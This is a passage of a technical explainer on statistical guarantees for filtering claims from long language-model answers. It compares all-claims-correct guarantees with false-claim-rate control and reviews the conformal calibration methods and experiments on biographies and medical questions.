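# All-claims-correct guarantees and false-claim-rate control for long-form language model outputs

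## What each guarantee promises about a filtered answer

A long answer from a large language model can mix true and false statements. In claim filtering, a program splits the finished answer into claims that can each be judged true or false on their own, deletes the claims in which the model seems least confident, and shows the reader the rest. Researchers have attached two kinds of statistical guarantee to the deletion rule. An all-claims-correct guarantee limits the probability that a filtered answer contains any false claim. False-claim-rate control limits the expected fraction of kept claims that are false. Both limits can be set to the same number, such as 5%, and a reader who confuses them can badly misjudge how often an answer contains a mistake.

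### From answer to filtered answer

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes the pipeline that later filters build on. A model writes an answer, and a second prompt splits it into claims. A scoring function gives each claim a confidence score, which is higher when the claim seems more likely to be true. The filter keeps every claim whose score reaches a threshold, and a last prompt merges the remaining claims into prose. One example in the paper is a sentence that correctly calls Abraham Lincoln the 16th US president but gives his birthplace as Idaho, when he was born in Kentucky. If the birthplace claim gets the lowest score, a threshold just above that score removes it and keeps the rest of the sentence.

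The scores are guesses at whether each claim is true. Mohri and Hashimoto tried asking GPT-4 how confident it was in each claim, and also sampled five further answers to the same question and counted how many repeated the claim. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) say in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* that such scores are only weakly related to whether a claim is true. A score of 0.8 is therefore a poor guide by itself to how often claims with that score are false, so the filter needs a calibration set of answers whose claims someone has already labelled true or false. The user chooses a target level α, and a calibration procedure looks for a threshold that meets it. The guarantee holds even if the scoring function is poor, but the filter then removes many true claims, because only a high threshold removes false claims that have high scores.

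The labels determine which claims count as true. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled claims by hand, with the help of Google searches, as factual, subjective, unverifiable or false. They counted subjective claims as correct and unverifiable ones as errors. For their medical answers, Cherian and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo to label each claim by whether a reference answer supported it. A threshold calibrated on such labels limits the claims that GPT-3.5-Turbo labels as unsupported, which is close to limiting false claims only if the labelling is good.

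### Exchangeability and marginal guarantees

Applying the guarantee to a new answer requires assuming that it is exchangeable with the labelled calibration answers, meaning that it could have been any one of them and their order carries no information. Suppose there are 99 calibration answers and one new answer, and each has a lowest threshold that would remove all its false claims. If the hundred answers are exchangeable, the new one's threshold is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. When the calibration thresholds are sorted from lowest to highest, the chance that the new answer needs a higher threshold than the 90th is therefore at most 10%. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, present this ranking argument as the crucial step in the proof behind split conformal calibration, the usual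 way of choosing a threshold for an all-claims-correct guarantee.

The argument applies to any language model and subject matter, whatever the quality of the scores. It holds if all the questions are drawn independently from one source. It does not cover calibrating on biographies and then filtering answers about drug interactions, or calibrating on one version of a model and filtering the output of the next.

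A guarantee obtained in this way is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over questions and calibration sets, not for each question. In an example from Angelopoulos and Bates, a procedure that is always right for 90% of the population and always wrong for the other 10% still meets a 90% marginal guarantee. Cherian and colleagues found a milder disparity in filtered answers, which were substantially less likely to be free of errors when their subjects were likely to be rare in the model's training data. No method can give a useful guarantee for every individual question without strong assumptions about the distribution of the data, but guarantees for groups named in advance are possible.

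The averaging over calibration sets also matters because a user normally has just one. For a 90% target and 1,000 calibration examples, Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that the true success rate typically lies between 88% and 92%, depending on which examples are in the set. The range is wider for smaller sets. Mohri and Hashimoto had 50 labelled answers per dataset, calibrated on half and tested on the other half. They reported a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across random splits, though some of that spread must come from measuring the result on only 25 answers. Learn then test, a calibration method that tests candidate thresholds and certifies those whose risk is below target, accounts for the chance of an unlucky calibration set by having the user also set δ, the permitted probability that the chosen threshold misses the target.

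### The two losses as formulas

Suppose answer $i$ contains claims $j = 1, \dots, k_i$. Claim $j$ has a confidence score $p_{ij}$ and a label $Y_{ij}$, equal to 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. At threshold τ, the number of claims kept and the number of false claims kept are

$$R_i(\tau) = \sum_{j=1}^{k_i} \mathbf{1}\{p_{ij} \ge \tau\}, \qquad V_i(\tau) = \sum_{j=1}^{k_i} (1 - Y_{ij})\,\mathbf{1}\{p_{ij} \ge \tau\}.$$

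Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, write down the loss behind each guarantee. In the notation above, the two are

$$A_i(\tau) = \mathbf{1}\{V_i(\tau) \ge 1\}, \qquad F_i(\tau) = \frac{V_i(\tau)}{\max(R_i(\tau),\, 1)}.$$

The indicator $A_i$ is 1 if the filtered answer contains any false claim and 0 otherwise, and $F_i$ is the fraction of kept claims that are false. An all-claims-correct guarantee at level α means $\mathbb{E}[A] = \mathbb{P}(V \ge 1) \le \alpha$, and false-claim-rate control at level α means $\mathbb{E}[F] \le \alpha$. Both expectations are taken over the new answer and the calibration set, which determines the threshold. Papers usually call the second condition false discovery rate (FDR) control, but some also use "FDR" for the fraction in a single answer. A filter with an FDR of 5% in the usual sense may well produce individual answers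 in which half the claims are false.

The maximum in the denominator makes the fraction zero when the filter removes every claim. *Conformal Policy Control* uses this convention, as does *IntroConformal* (2026), which filters the output of models that take images as well as text. The convention is reasonable because an empty answer contains no false claims. But a filter that deletes every claim satisfies both guarantees at any α, so the error level means little without a measure of how much the filter keeps. Two such measures are retention, the fraction of all original claims kept, and recall of true claims, the fraction of the original true claims kept.

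Empty answers also lower the average error rate. Suppose a filter meets a 5% target exactly and leaves 40% of its answers empty. For a user who sees only the non-empty answers, the expected false-claim fraction is 0.05/0.6, or 8.3%. The same arithmetic applies to the all-claims-correct guarantee.

### Why the implication runs one way

For any single answer the fraction cannot exceed the indicator. If the filter keeps no false claim, both are zero. If it keeps at least one, the indicator equals 1 and the fraction is at most 1. Taking expectations gives

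$$\mathbb{E}[F] \le \mathbb{E}[A] = \mathbb{P}(V \ge 1),$$

so any filter with an all-claims-correct guarantee at α also has false-claim-rate control at α. The two quantities coincide when an answer keeps only one claim, and they tend to separate as answers get longer.

In the other direction there is only a weak bound. Suppose the filter never keeps more than $m$ claims. An answer with at least one false claim then has a false-claim fraction of at least $1/m$, so $A \le mF$ and

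$$\mathbb{P}(V \ge 1) \le m\,\mathbb{E}[F] \le m\alpha.$$

With 20 claims and α at 5%, the right-hand side is 100%, so the bound rules out nothing. No tighter bound holds in general, because very different arrangements of errors can give the same expected fraction of false claims. In each row below, every answer keeps 20 claims.

| How the errors fall | Expected false-claim fraction | Probability of any false claim |
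|---|---|---|
| One answer in 20 is false throughout, the others are clean | 5% | 5% |
| Each claim is false with probability 5%, independently | 5% | 64% |
| Every answer contains exactly one false claim | 5% | 100% |

The middle row comes from $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$. At the same error rate per claim, an answer with five claims contains an error 23% of the time and one with 50 claims 92% of the time. For an answer with 20 independent claims to contain an error only 5% of the time, each claim would have to be wrong only about 0.26% of the time. Longer answers need a lower error rate per claim to meet the same guarantee, which is the main reason to expect an all-claims-correct filter to delete more text from them.

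Real errors are probably not independent. A model that confuses two people with the same name is likely to get several facts wrong together, which moves the figures from the middle row towards the top one. False-claim-rate control doesn't limit how far they move, so that has to be measured.

False-claim-rate control also limits very bad answers to some extent. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the false-claim fraction reaches $t$ is at most $\alpha/t$, so at α = 5% no more than 10% of answers can have half or more of their kept claims false. A user can limit such answers directly with a version of Mohri and Hashimoto's method that ensures, with probability at least 1 − α, that at least a chosen fraction of the kept claims is true. Setting that fraction to 100% gives the all-claims-correct guarantee, and Mohri and Hashimoto found that lowering it brought only small gains.

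### What happens when the threshold rises

Raising the threshold can only remove claims, and removing a claim cannot create an error. As the threshold rises, the indicator therefore stays the same or falls from 1 to 0, which makes it a monotone loss. This property requires that each claim's label not depend on the rest of the answer. It also requires that the merged text be correct exactly when all its claims are, which Mohri and Hashimoto state as an assumption.

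The false-claim fraction is not monotone, so a stricter filter can increase it. Suppose an answer has five claims, and the only false one has the highest score. Raising the threshold removes the true claims first, so the fraction rises from 20% to 25%, 33%, 50% and 100%, then drops to zero when the false claim is removed. This would never happen with perfect scores, but in practice a false claim can receive a high score.

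Monotonicity matters for calibration because a threshold chosen from limited data needs a safety margin, and with a monotone loss, raising the threshold provides one. Conformal risk control, a calibration method that bounds the expected loss on a new answer, relies on monotonicity in its proof. In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) showed that the method can fail completely without it, by constructing worst-case non-monotone losses whose expected value comes arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever target the user sets. Averaged over many answers, the false-claim fraction usually does fall as the threshold rises, and Angelopoulos and Bates describe it as nearly monotone. But this is not guaranteed, so filters that target the fraction need some other argument to prove their guarantee.

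One repair is to replace the fraction at each threshold with the largest value it takes at that threshold or any stricter one. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that their method then works again, but the repaired loss can be much larger than the actual fraction. In the five-claim answer with the overconfident error, the repaired loss is 100% even when all five claims are kept and only 20% of them are false. Whenever the top-scoring claim in an answer is false, the repaired loss equals the all-or-nothing indicator for that answer, so it loses the leniency that was the reason for using a fraction.

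### Family-wise error and false discovery

Statisticians faced the same choice decades earlier, when testing many hypotheses at once. The family-wise error rate is the probability of making at least one false rejection in a family of tests, and methods for controlling it date from the early 1950s. In *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) proposed instead limiting the expected proportion of false rejections among all rejections. They counted a rejected null hypothesis as a discovery, which corresponds to a kept claim in claim filtering, so keeping a false claim is a false discovery. They also introduced the zero-when-empty convention and proved that controlling the family-wise error rate also controls the false discovery rate.

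They argued that family-wise control often misses real findings to provide protection that nobody needs. They re-examined a trial that compared two clot-dissolving treatments on 15 cardiac and other events in 421 heart-attack patients. At a 5% family-wise level, the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of tests, accepted three differences. Their own procedure at a 5% false discovery rate accepted four, and the fourth was the reduction in deaths. They thought family-wise control matters when a single false inference is likely to make the overall conclusion wrong, but matters less when the conclusion can hold despite a few errors, or in screening, where false leads mainly add work for the next stage.

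The false discovery rate is now used well beyond clinical trials. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply it to audits of AI models, where a discovery is a reported pattern in a model's behaviour. They found false discovery rates of roughly 40% to 95% for existing approaches in which a language model searches for patterns without such control. Claim filters borrow this literature's definitions of error rates more than its procedures for controlling them. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure starts from a p-value for each hypothesis, whereas the basic claim filter has only a confidence score of unknown meaning and a set of labelled answers.

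### Averaging over answers or pooling over claims

"The fraction of false claims" can refer to two different averages. The loss $F_i$ belongs to one answer, and false-claim-rate control bounds its mean over answers, so that a two-claim answer weighs as much as a fifty-claim one. The alternative is to pool all the kept claims and ask what share of them is false:

$$\text{averaged over answers: } \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{V_i}{\max(R_i, 1)}, \qquad \text{pooled over claims: } \frac{\sum_i V_i}{\max\left(1, \sum_i R_i\right)}.$$

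Suppose one filtered answer keeps two claims, one of them false, and another keeps 18 claims, all true. The false-claim fraction averaged over answers is 25%, while the fraction pooled over all claims is 5%. If instead the short answer has no false claims and the long one has nine, the average is still 25%, but the pooled fraction is 45%. Empty answers lower the average but don't change the pooled fraction.

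*Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (2026) uses the pooled version. Its system extracts individual items of information from medical documents. For each domain and category, it uses the lowest threshold at which the pooled error share on the calibration set is at most α, with targets of 5% for drug labels and 10% for radiology reports. Unlike conformal risk control, this rule adds no margin for sampling error, and the pooled share is not monotone, so the paper's stated bound on new data looks more like an approximation than a finite-sample guarantee. Benjamini and Hochberg also considered a pooled ratio, the expected number of false discoveries divided by the expected number of discoveries. They decided against it because it always equals 1 when every possible discovery is false, so no procedure can control it in that case.

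When claims are pooled across answers, an all-claims-correct guarantee no longer implies control of the false-claim rate. Suppose 90 of 100 filtered answers keep one true claim each and the other ten keep 20 false claims each. Then 10% of the answers contain an error, which fits an all-claims-correct guarantee at α = 10%, and the false-claim fraction averaged over answers is also 10%. But 200 of the 290 kept claims, or 69%, are false. The average over answers is relevant to someone who reads one answer at a time, but someone who loads every kept claim into a database needs the pooled fraction, which neither guarantee limits.

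## Biographies filtered until every remaining claim is correct

Mohri and Hashimoto built the original all-claims-correct filter from split conformal prediction, a method that normally answers a question with a set of candidates large enough to contain the right one with a chosen probability. Such a set is useful when the candidates are ten species of bird, but not when they are biographies, because nobody could list every biography that might be right, or use the list. Earlier researchers had mostly applied the method to multiple-choice questions or to single tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. Mohri and Hashimoto instead used one text to represent a whole set.

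### Correctness as entailment

One statement entails another if the other must be true whenever it is. That Abraham Lincoln was born at Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky, entails that he was born in Kentucky, which in turn entails that he was born in the United States. An output $y$ is correct, in this view, when the truth $y^*$ entails it. Mohri and Hashimoto define the entailment set of an output as all the statements specific enough to entail it:

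$$E(y) = \{\,y' : y' \Rightarrow y\,\}.$$

An output is correct exactly when its entailment set contains the truth. For example, the sentence "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" stands for the set of all statements that place his birth somewhere in Kentucky. Conformal prediction can guarantee with a chosen probability that this set contains the truth, and therefore that the sentence is correct, without anyone having to list the set's members.

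Deleting claims from a text enlarges the set of statements that entail it. A statement entails a text with three claims only if it entails all three, so dropping one claim removes a condition. An empty text makes no claims, so every statement entails it. A filter that keeps deleting will therefore eventually reach a correct output, whatever the model wrote, and calibration only has to set how much the filter deletes.

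This definition of correctness does not measure completeness. One of GPT-4's biographies in the paper described the architect Zelma Wilson's work on solar energy, named two of her buildings and gave her dates. Filtering at α = 0.2 left only the statement that she was an American architect, which still counts as a full success.

### Calibrating the threshold

Calibration starts from $n$ answers whose claims someone has labelled. For each answer $i$, the procedure finds the lowest threshold that is safe along with every stricter one:

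$$r_i = \inf\{\,t : \text{the output is correct at every threshold } t' \ge t\,\}.$$

The condition about stricter thresholds is needed because a model writes the merged text afresh at each threshold, and could introduce an error at 0.6 that was absent at 0.5. If merging neither adds nor drops claims, $r_i$ is simply the score of the highest-scoring false claim in the answer. An answer with no false claims gets the lowest possible value.

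The simpler version also takes less work, since each claim needs only one label. Mohri and Hashimoto give an alternative for people who don't trust the merging step. The labeller rechecks the merged text each time a claim is added, and stops at the first text that contains an error.

The procedure then sorts the $n$ values and takes the one at rank

$$\ell = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

as the cutoff for all future answers. Suppose there are nine labelled biographies, and the highest-scoring false claims in them have scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40, 0.45, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.95. For α = 0.2 the rank is ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, so the cutoff is 0.70. For α = 0.1 the rank is 9 and the cutoff is 0.95. Any smaller α calls for a tenth value, which doesn't exist, and the only safe choice left is to delete everything. In general α must be at least 1/(n+1), so a 5% target needs at least 19 labelled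 answers and a 1% target at least 99.

### Why the bound holds

Let $r_{n+1}$ be the value for the new answer, which nobody knows because its claims have no labels. Assume that no two of the $n+1$ values are equal. If the answers are exchangeable, the new value is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to $n+1$. It lies at or below the cutoff $r_{(\ell)}$ exactly when its rank is at most $\ell$, so

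$$\mathbb{P}\left(r_{n+1} \le r_{(\ell)}\right) = \frac{\ell}{n+1} \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

If $r_{n+1}$ is at or below the cutoff, the cutoff is a safe threshold for the new answer and the output is correct, which proves the guarantee.

An upper bound follows from the rounding. Rounding up adds less than one to the rank, so the probability above is less than $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$. To turn this into a limit on how often outputs are correct, one also needs the converse, that an output correct at the cutoff stays correct at every stricter threshold. This holds for nested outputs, where raising the threshold can only enlarge the entailment set, and deleting claims produces nested outputs as long as the merging step is faithful. The result is

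$$1-\alpha \;\le\; \mathbb{P}(\text{every remaining claim is correct}) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

Without nesting, the lower bound still holds, because an output that is correct at the cutoff but not beyond it only raises the success rate.

With 25 calibration answers and α = 0.2, the exact probability that every remaining claim is correct is 21/26, or 80.8%. With 1,000 answers, it is within a tenth of a percentage point of the target. So when the filter deletes a lot of text, it is because meeting the target with those scores and a single threshold requires it, not because the proof's bound is loose.

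The assumption about ties matters because the filter keeps claims that score exactly at the cutoff, so a false claim with that score would survive. Scores based on five extra samples take only a few values, which makes ties common, so Mohri and Hashimoto add a little random noise to break them. Ties can also invalidate the upper bound. Answers without false claims all share the same lowest value, and if enough answers are fully correct before filtering, the filter can leave every answer unchanged and exceed its target by a wide margin. For example, about 78% of GPT-4's answers to one set of questions were fully correct before filtering, so a target of 70% would have required no deletions.

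### The tests on GPT-4

Mohri and Hashimoto ran their experiments in the winter of 2023–24 with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. GPT-4 wrote the answers, split them into claims and merged the surviving claims. The researchers took the first 50 inputs from each of three datasets: people's names from FActScore, for which GPT-4 wrote biographies; real Google queries from NaturalQuestions; and mathematics problems from MATH, where each step of a solution counted as a claim. They did the labelling themselves because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels for earlier research, and they finished it before running any experiment.

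They compared five ways of scoring claims by how many claims survived filtering, since the guarantee holds for any scores. Two were practical methods: GPT-4's stated confidence, and frequency scoring, the count over five extra samples, with ties broken by stated confidence. The other three were reference points: random scores, scores that favour claims near the start of the answer, and oracle scores based on the labels. Of the practical methods, frequency scoring looked the most promising.

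To check the guarantee, they repeated the random split into calibration and test halves 1,000 times. On average, the share of fully correct outputs followed the target closely. This is a good check on the code, but it gives little evidence about deployment, because a random split makes the two halves exchangeable by construction.

Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, repeated the exercise at a much larger scale. They used automated labels and biographies of 8,541 people written by two small open models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct. The average success rate again matched the targets, which ranged from 50% to 90%. But it often missed them within 77 subgroups based on attributes such as nationality, sex and how much structured data Wikidata holds about the person. In some settings, the gap between target and actual success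 rate averaged as much as 10 percentage points across the subgroups. Liu and Wu reduced these gaps by using group membership in the calibration.

Mohri and Hashimoto report slightly different figures in their introduction and results for how much text the filter kept.

| Task | Fully correct outputs, before and after (introduction) | Improvement (results) | Claims removed for that improvement (results) |
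|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore biographies | 30% to 80% | about 25% to about 80% | about half |
| NaturalQuestions | 78% to 93% | about 15 points | about a quarter |
| MATH | 75% to 95% | about 15 points | about 10% |

The removal figures correspond to the improvements reported in the results. On MATH, removing about 10% of the claims raised the success rate to roughly 90%, so reaching the 95% given in the introduction must have required removing at least that much text, and probably more. All of these numbers are rough, because with 50 answers per task, a success rate of 80% has a standard error of almost 6 percentage points. They also describe a model that is now several generations old, and a newer model would have different error rates before filtering and need its own calibration.

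The biographies are the most informative case because most of them contained at least one error before filtering. At α = 0.2, the filter removed around half the claims from most biographies, rather than simply deleting the difficult ones and passing the easy ones. For the name John Estes, GPT-4 had listed four different people, and the filter kept only the blues guitarist Sleepy John Estes. A few biographies lost every claim, including that of the Colombian high jumper Luis Guillermo Rivera, for whom the reader instead got a statement of uncertainty and a suggestion to try a search engine.

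Mohri and Hashimoto made the amount of text removed more even across answers by scoring each claim by its rank within its own answer, so that the filter removes a similar percentage from each. This removed more text overall, because a rank-based filter removes about the same share of an answer with no errors as of one that is mostly wrong.

In the paper's mathematics example, unlike in a biography, the final answer depends on earlier steps. GPT-4 had to add three powers of $i$, the square root of −1, and wrongly evaluated $i^{-25}$ as $i$ instead of $-i$. The filter removed that step and the final answer, leaving two correct steps for the reader to complete. These happened to form a coherent partial solution, but the method doesn't ensure this, because it assesses each step without considering which other steps it depends on.

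### How one confident error sets the threshold

Each calibration answer contributes only the score of its highest-scoring false claim. If a biography has 19 true claims and one wrong birth year that scores 0.95, its value is 0.95, whatever the true claims score. In the example with nine biographies, lowering α from 0.2 to 0.1 raised the cutoff from 0.70 to 0.95. A single false claim in one biography would therefore remove every true claim scoring between those two cutoffs from every future answer.

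As α shrinks, the cutoff moves further into the tail of these worst cases. At the smallest usable α, it equals the highest score that any false claim in the calibration set received. With 25 calibration answers, the cutoff already reaches that score at α = 0.05.

Removing every false claim is harder when an answer contains several. Suppose an answer contains five false claims, and each independently has the same chance of scoring above the threshold. Removing all five 80% of the time requires that chance to be at most 4.4%, and removing them all 95% of the time requires it to be at most 1.0%. The threshold then has to be above about 99% of all false claims, and only true claims that score above it survive. That might be most of them if the scores separate true claims from false ones well, but it can be very few with the scores available in practice.

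A false claim that appears in all five extra samples gets the highest possible frequency score. If more than a fraction α of answers contain such a claim, the threshold must be at the top of the scale, where only the tie-breaker separates true claims from false ones. More samples would make the scale finer but wouldn't help with errors that the model repeats every time.

In a later test on biographies, the basic filter removed almost every claim. Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, applied it to 2,000 biographies written by GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older and weaker model than GPT-4, using 1,500 for calibration and 500 for testing. The filter met its targets, with success rates of 81%, 90% and 95%, but kept on average only 2%, 1% and 1% of the claims in each biography. Noh and colleagues attribute this to the filter's reliance on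 a single extreme claim. Their own method, one of several later attempts to keep more text, kept 43%, 25% and 13% at the same targets.

Mohri and Hashimoto kept about half of the claims at α = 0.2, while Noh and colleagues kept 2%. The difference is probably due in part to the weaker model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, and to the length of its biographies, which averaged about 27 claims each. Labelling may matter as much. GPT-3.5-Turbo also labelled the claims in these biographies by comparing each one with passages from Wikipedia. If it wrongly marks a true claim as false, the calibration treats that claim as an error, and since true claims tend to score high, the mislabelled claim will often set the value for its biography. If the labeller made this mistake for only 1% of claims, a biography with 27 claims, all of them true, would have a 24% chance of containing at least one apparent error. That exceeds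 the 20% allowed by α = 0.2, so the threshold would have to rise, removing true claims.

Noh and colleagues also tested the basic filter on answers to questions from experts in 32 fields. Whether the target was 80%, 90% or 95%, the filter kept about 13% of the claims and had a success rate of 91%. That rate is above the 80% target by far more than the upper bound allows, and below the 95% target. Tied scores would explain both results. If the threshold is stuck at the top of the scale, raising the target changes nothing, and the filter keeps every claim with the top score, including the false ones.

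Researchers still use the same calibration, now mostly for systems that look up documents before answering. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses the highest-scoring unsupported claim in each calibration answer, with scores that depend on how well the retrieved documents match the claim. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) applies the filter to an agent that chooses its own searches. Under stricter targets, fewer answers kept any claims, but those that did were more often fully supported, so the improvement in those experiments didn't come only from counting empty answers as correct.

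### Requiring only a fraction of claims to be correct

To reduce the damage a single false claim does, one can tolerate a few, and Mohri and Hashimoto's relaxed version requires only a fraction $a$ of the remaining claims to be correct. The calibration differs only in its definition of a safe threshold, which now requires the fraction of true claims to be at least $a$ at that threshold and at every stricter one. They set $a$ to 0.7 for the biographies, 0.9 for NaturalQuestions and 0.8 for MATH.

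The gains were small, probably in large part because of the requirement about stricter thresholds. Suppose the highest-scoring false claim in a biography ranks third. When the filter keeps only the top three claims, two thirds of them are true, which is less than 0.7, so that threshold is unsafe and the biography gets the same value as under the strict rule. The relaxed rule can only help when at least three true claims outrank the first false one, or at least nine when $a$ = 0.9. Many of the NaturalQuestions answers in the paper are only a sentence or two long, and an answer with fewer than ten claims can't contain a false one and still be 90% correct, so for those answers the relaxed and strict targets are the same. The relaxation helps least with very high-scoring false claims, which are the ones that force the threshold up.

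The relaxed guarantee also allows more false claims than it may seem to. With $a$ = 0.7 and α = 0.2, one answer in five could consist entirely of false claims, and 30% of the claims in the other answers could be false, for an expected false-claim fraction of 44%. Limiting the expected fraction directly requires a different calibration.

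## Medical answers that keep more text by accepting a weaker promise

Filtering an answer to meet a 90% all-claims-correct guarantee can remove nearly all of the text a patient would find useful. Cherian and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo, "How often is a shingles vaccine required?" It answered that adults aged 50 and older typically receive the vaccine once in their lives, as two doses two to six months apart, and recommended consulting a healthcare provider. Mohri and Hashimoto's basic filter, with a 90% target, removed almost all of this answer. Cherian and colleagues' filter kept almost all of it, but the stated probability that every remaining claim was correct fell to 63%.

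Besides having a lower probability, the second filter uses a better confidence score and a threshold that depends on the question. The score and threshold can each keep more text without weakening the guarantee. The shingles example changes all three at once, so it can't show how much text each one saved. Experiments on thousands of other medical questions separate their effects better.

### The medical questions and their labels

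The shingles question comes from MedLFQA, a benchmark that Jeong, Hwang and colleagues assembled from existing collections of health questions for *OLAPH* (2024). Each question has a reference answer, but doctors and other experts wrote only a minority of these answers.

| Collection | Questions | Who wrote the reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| HealthSearchQA | 3,077 | GPT-4 |
| K-QA Silver | 904 | GPT-4 |
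| MedicationQA | 666 | Medical experts |
| K-QA Golden | 201 | Physicians |
| LiveQA | 100 | Medical experts |

GPT-4 wrote about 80% of the reference answers. Expert answers are expensive. *K-QA* (2024) reports that the 201 physician answers took roughly 400 hours of skilled work and cost about $26,000. To check GPT-4's answers, Jeong and colleagues had three doctors compare them with the physicians' answers to the K-QA Golden questions. The doctors rated GPT-4's answers better on several criteria, including omissions and the likelihood of harm. This is encouraging but indirect evidence, since the check didn't cover the nearly 4,000 questions for which GPT-4's answer is the only reference.

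Cherian and colleagues removed some questions that weren't about health and had GPT-3.5-Turbo write a new answer to each remaining question. GPT-4o split these answers into claims, which GPT-3.5-Turbo labelled against the reference answers. A later false-claim-rate experiment reuses this dataset, so the weaknesses of the labels affect that experiment too.

The main weakness is that a true claim counts as false if the reference answer omits it. The new answers contain about 17 claims each, while the reference answers average only about 55 to 120 words, depending on the collection. Noh and colleagues reproduce an example from the dataset in which the claims that reactive arthritis causes joint stiffness and fatigue are labeled false, although both are common symptoms. As with the biographies, such labels probably make an all-claims-correct filter delete more than it should.

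Even by these labels, many of the medical answers were good before filtering. Noh and colleagues applied an uncalibrated filter that kept 97% of the claims, and 56% of the filtered answers contained no unsupported claim. The same filter also kept 97% of the claims in the GPT-3.5-Turbo biographies they tested, but only 12% of those filtered answers contained no unsupported claim.

### A threshold that depends on the question

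To measure how much worse the basic filter does on obscure subjects, Cherian and colleagues grouped biographies by how many views the subject's Wikipedia article received in January 2023. Noh and colleagues report that, in a sample of the same biographies filtered with an 80% target, 26% of those in the least-viewed group still contained a false claim, compared with 16% in the middle group and 15% in the most-viewed group. The gap was smaller with a 90% target, where 13% of filtered biographies in the least-viewed group and 9% in the most-viewed group contained a false claim.

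Cherian and colleagues address this by making the threshold a function of the question and answer. Their method starts from another way of describing the basic threshold. As before, $r_i$ is the score of the highest-scoring false claim in calibration answer $i$. Apart from a small correction for sample size, the basic threshold is the number $t$ that minimises the total of this penalty over the calibration answers:

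$$\ell_\alpha(r_i - t) = (1-\alpha)\max(r_i - t,\,0) + \alpha\max(t - r_i,\,0).$$

The first term applies when the threshold is too low and lets a false claim through, and the second applies when the threshold is higher than necessary for the answer. At α = 0.1, the penalty for being too low is nine times the penalty for being too high by the same amount, so the best $t$ lies above about 90% of the values.

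The next step is to replace the constant $t$ with a weighted sum of features, $g(x) = \beta^\top\Phi(x)$, and fit the weights β to minimise the same penalty. For the medical answers, the features were the lengths of the question and answer, the mean and spread of the answer's confidence scores, and the collection the question came from. If one of the features indicates whether a question belongs to a group, the best-fitting threshold is high enough for about 90% of the answers in that group, because otherwise changing the group's weight would lower the total penalty.

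This balance is only approximate for a new question. To make it exact, the method includes the new question in the fit, tries every possible value for its unknown $r$, and randomises slightly at the boundary. If the answers are exchangeable, then for every group $G$ on the list,

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{every remaining claim is correct} \mid X \in G) = 1-\alpha.$$

The groups can overlap, so the guarantee can hold for questions from one collection and also for long questions. But someone has to choose the groups before calibration, and the filter must be able to assign a question to its groups without using any labels. The guarantee still holds only on average over the questions in a group and over calibration sets.

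Narrower groups make the guarantee more informative but leave less data for setting each threshold. When Noh and colleagues calibrated a separate threshold for each of 24 groups, the success rates were close to the target on average but varied a lot between runs. Merging the groups into eight clusters made the results steadier but made the guarantee for each original group approximate. They also tried a stricter method that aims to meet the target within ranges of the calibration score as well as within groups. On biographies with an 80% target, the stricter method kept 3% to 11% of the claims, depending on the group, while their own method kept at least 40% in each group.

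However, a guarantee for each group doesn't always reduce the total amount of text kept. In the biography experiment, Cherian and colleagues' filter kept more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones because it no longer used one threshold for both.

### Learning a score that survives calibration

Cherian and colleagues also looked for a better confidence score. At α = 0.1, their filter kept 24% of the claims in the medical answers on average when it used frequency scores. A learned combination of scores raised this to 39% without weakening the 90% guarantee.

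The combination is a weighted sum of four scores: the frequency score, the model's stated probability that the claim is correct, the claim's position in the answer, and the probability the model assigns to the letter T when prompted to label the claim T or F. The method chooses the weights that keep the most claims after calibration. Ordinary training to predict which claims are true would treat all mistakes alike, but only mistakes that affect which claims end up above the threshold change how much text the filter keeps.

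The difficulty is that changing the weights also moves the threshold. In the basic filter, the threshold equals the score of one particular false claim in one calibration answer. If the weights change very slightly, the same claim still sets the threshold, so the threshold changes at the same rate as that claim's score. When the threshold depends on $d$ features, it depends on the scores of $d$ such claims:

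$$\hat\tau(x;\theta) = \Phi(x)^\top \Phi_B^{-1}\, r_B(\theta).$$

Here θ contains the weights in the score, and $B$ is the set of $d$ calibration answers whose values the fitted function matches exactly. Cherian and colleagues prove that this formula gives the correct derivative under mild conditions. They also use a smooth approximation to the abrupt choice between keeping and removing a claim, which lets them improve the weights by gradient descent.

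They used 1,421 questions for this training, then repeatedly split the rest into 2,354 for calibration and 500 for testing. Because the final calibration uses answers not used in training, badly chosen weights would reduce retention but wouldn't invalidate the guarantee. Training with thresholds that adapt to the question still matters, though. In a simulated regression problem, an earlier method that optimised for a single average guarantee sometimes produced narrower prediction intervals, but they were much too narrow where the data varied most.

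### Multiplying the scores within an answer

Noh and colleagues kept the fixed all-claims-correct target and changed how the filter chooses claims. The basic filter compares each claim with the threshold separately. An answer with 20 claims that all score 0.98 passes as easily as an answer with five, though it has four times as many chances to contain an error. Their method, MACI (multi-LLM adaptive conformal inference), sorts an answer's claims from highest to lowest score and multiplies the scores in that order. It keeps the first

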